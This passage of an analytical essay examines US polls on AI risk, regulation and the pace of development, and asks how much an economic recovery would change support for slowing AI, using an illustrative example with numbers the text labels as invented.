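| Ortutay and Sanders | How important is it for the government to keep AI under human control? | About 80% extremely or very important |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all |
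| Quinnipiac University Poll | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Which of four options on the pace of development is closest to your view? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. If about a third of the respondents were Republicans, the margin of error for them was around five points, so the true Republican figure could be slightly below half.

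Quinnipiac used the word "potentially" in its survival question and didn't ask how likely the threat is. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that AI will wipe out humanity could reasonably be very concerned, so the 73% who were at least somewhat concerned may have very different estimates of the risk. Quinnipiac also found that 52% of Americans worried more about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own, two dangers that may require different rules.

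Support for a policy is usually more convincing when the poll question mentions a drawback. The question about safety standards mentions slower development, but most people already want AI to slow down, so for them that is a benefit. Mentioning an extra cost can change answers a lot. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% supported a new data centre in their area, but only 23% did if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill.

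Wording affects the size of a majority more than its direction. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys on AI, all of which found more negative than positive answers. In Pew's survey, which offered a middle answer, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of nearly six to one. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good, a ratio of less than two to one.

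Roser included only surveys that recruit people at random. Polls of volunteers can be badly wrong. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed.

Results on speed are also fairly consistent between pollsters. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did. Still, 63% answered "too quickly", almost the same share as in the AP-NORC poll.

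### Which answers could an economic recovery change?

Fear of losing jobs is the most likely to change with the economy, since people who can easily find new work have less to lose. Some of the demand for the government to protect workers might also fade when the economy improves, though people can value such protection in good times too.

Opinions on speed are harder to predict because people have different reasons for them. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing jobs to AI, including his own. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, wanted to protect children and privacy. A stronger job market might reassure someone like Theusch a little, but it wouldn't address Stewart's concerns.

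An economic recovery seems least likely to affect fear that AI will end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who worry about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived in the same economy. Liberals may have judged it more harshly after Donald Trump returned to office, so the economy could have had some influence, but politics is the simpler explanation.

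Demand for regulation has also changed much less than job fear. In Quinnipiac's polls between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. The share of workers concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. But the share of Americans who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose only from 69% to 74%, a change close to the limit of sampling error. If job fear were the main reason for wanting regulation, that share should probably have risen more.

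Higher incomes may make people more hopeful about AI without making them much less worried. In the March poll, 79% of people in households earning under $50,000 were at least somewhat concerned about AI, compared with 76% of those in households earning over $200,000. Excitement differed much more, at 29% and 52%. A year earlier, Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found that poorer Americans tended to see AI as a threat and richer ones as a benefit.

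### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose 60% of people are gloomy about the economy, and 70% of them want to slow AI. Among everyone else, 55% want to slow it. Total support is then:

0.60 × 70% + 0.40 × 55% = 64%

Now suppose the economy recovers and only 40% of people are still gloomy:

0.40 × 70% + 0.60 × 55% = 61%

Support falls by only three points when the share of gloomy people falls by 20 points, because the gap in support between the two groups is 15 points (0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03). Two polls the size of AP-NORC's could easily miss this change, since the margin of error for the difference between them is about four points.

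All these numbers are invented. The total matches the AP-NORC result, but that poll's published results don't compare people who are gloomy about the economy with everyone else.

The example assumes that gloom causes the whole gap, so that people who cheer up answer like those who were already cheerful. Political party could easily account for some of it. Suppose 60% of the gloomy people and 30% of the others are Democrats, and the rest are Republicans. With AP-NORC's figures of 76% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans, party alone would produce a gap of almost seven points. The economy would then account for the remaining eight or so, and a recovery would reduce support by less than two points.

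The example also assumes that the gap stays the same and nothing else changes. A recovery might end a run of alarming stories about layoffs, which could make even people who were never gloomy less worried. Support for slowing AI would then fall by more than three points. But AI will keep improving during the recovery, which could increase support.

A larger recovery would reduce support for slowing AI by more. In the July 2026 survey by Daniller and colleagues, the share of Americans who rated the economy as excellent or good was 33 points lower than just before the pandemic. If everyone else counts as gloomy, a return to the pre-pandemic level would cut the gloomy share by 33 points. If gloomy people remained 15 points more likely than others to support slowing AI, overall support would fall by about five points.

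For support to fall from 64% to 50% in the original example, about 92% of people who are gloomy about the economy and only 22% of the others would have to want AI slowed. No poll so far suggests a gap as large as 70 points.

### How to find out what the economy contributes

Pollsters could reduce this uncertainty considerably, starting by repeating questions in the same words. Two Fox News polls of registered voters show why. In one, voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say that the country was using AI too fast. The other, which Balara (2025) reported in December 2025, made voters choose between careful development and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. About 80% chose careful development, and the youngest voters were more cautious than the oldest. Anyone who treated the two results as a trend might think that the age groups had switched views,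 even though the polls asked different questions.

Surveys should also measure fears about jobs separately from fears about safety. Pollsters could ask people who want AI development slowed what their main reason is, and whether they would still want it slowed if their job were secure. The second question is hypothetical, so the answers would be only a rough guide, but they would be more informative than answers to a single question about how fast AI should develop.

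Surveys about AI also need to ask how people see the economy and their own chances of finding work. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to examine whether trust and perceived risk predict support for AI regulation. It accounted for income, education, politics and exposure to AI, among other things, but not for opinions on the economy. Pollsters should vary the order of the questions, because someone who has just described her money troubles may give a gloomier answer about AI.

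Comparing regions would help separate the effects of local conditions from those of national news. If unemployment rose in Ohio but not in Texas, and fear of AI rose equally in both, local unemployment would be an unlikely cause. The regions would need similar industries, since AI might threaten more jobs in one than in the other. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people includes only about 20 per state on average, so researchers would have to combine many polls.

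Comparing countries is a poor substitute because they differ in too many ways. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed. Yet people were pessimistic about jobs in a Pew survey, also of 37 countries, described in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026). *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that fear tends to be greater in wealthy countries with many daily users of AI.

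Polls should measure how much AI matters to people compared with other issues, as well as what they think of it. People can call almost everything important if they don't have to choose. Most AP-NORC respondents wanted the government to give high priority to protecting workers, limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. When Politico asked people for their biggest concern, 29% chose higher electricity costs, 24% chose blackouts and 21% chose job losses from AI. An open question about the country's most important problem would be a stricter test, because people would have to think of AI themselves.

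### Does fear for jobs change what people want?

Fear of losing work to machines can lead people to want different policies. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how politicians in 33 parliaments discuss AI and work, also reviews research on citizens' views. Older studies focused on compensation, such as unemployment benefits and retraining. More recent studies find that people also have opinions on slowing technological change, regulating AI and protecting existing jobs. Some people want to speed up the change, depending on what they think they and society will gain.

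Someone who fears for her job might want a ban, a benefit or a training course. Policymakers can't tell which of these she wants from a poll that measures only her fear.

*What is Work For?* (2026) surveyed about 5,700 people in four countries and found that the link between worry about AI and support for redistribution depends partly on why people work. People who believed AI was harming jobs in their industry tended to want more redistribution if they worked mainly for the money or because they valued the work itself. In Britain, workers over 41 who cared most about contributing to their community also supported redistribution more if they feared that AI would replace them, by a modest 0.18 standard deviations.

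These associations don't prove that fear changed anyone's politics. People who already favour redistribution may be quicker to believe that companies will use AI to cut jobs. Diana Mutz's experiments on trade are better evidence of cause, because changing the explanation for a job loss changed people's views on policy. Researchers could run a similar experiment by telling some people that AI had caused a layoff and others that weak sales had, then asking both groups about AI rules and unemployment benefits.

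People's views on regulating AI may depend more on how dangerous they think it is than on their occupation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analysed 14,239 survey observations and found that these views varied with income and perceived risk, but did not clearly differ between managers, skilled office workers and manual workers. This is another reason to doubt that a better job market would remove most of the demand for AI rules.

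### Rules made in a slump can lose support afterwards

A rule is more likely to last if people also have reasons to want it in good times. Proposals to tax employers who used little labour lost their urgency once the Second World War created a labour shortage, but the overtime law of 1938 survived. So safety tests for AI might keep their support in a boom, while limits on replacing workers might lose it.

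But unemployment was only about 4% when pollsters found these majorities in favor of AI rules. If high unemployment makes people more afraid, the polls may understate what Americans would demand in a recession. A government that ignored the fear, expecting it to fade, could end up writing rules in a hurry after large layoffs.

Support for regulation in general may also shrink when Congress proposes a particular law, because people can want rules and still distrust whoever writes them, even in a strong economy. Labow reports that 39% of Americans trust neither party to handle AI well. Fox News found that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a figure that had changed little since 2023.

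Some policies could adjust to the economy automatically. A law could extend unemployment benefits and pay for more retraining whenever the average job search exceeded a certain length, and reduce both as hiring recovered. Safety tests should not depend on the job market, because an AI system that can help someone attack a hospital is just as dangerous when unemployment is low. Putting the safety tests and the benefits in separate laws would reduce the risk that a later majority in Congress, no longer worried about jobs, would repeal both together.
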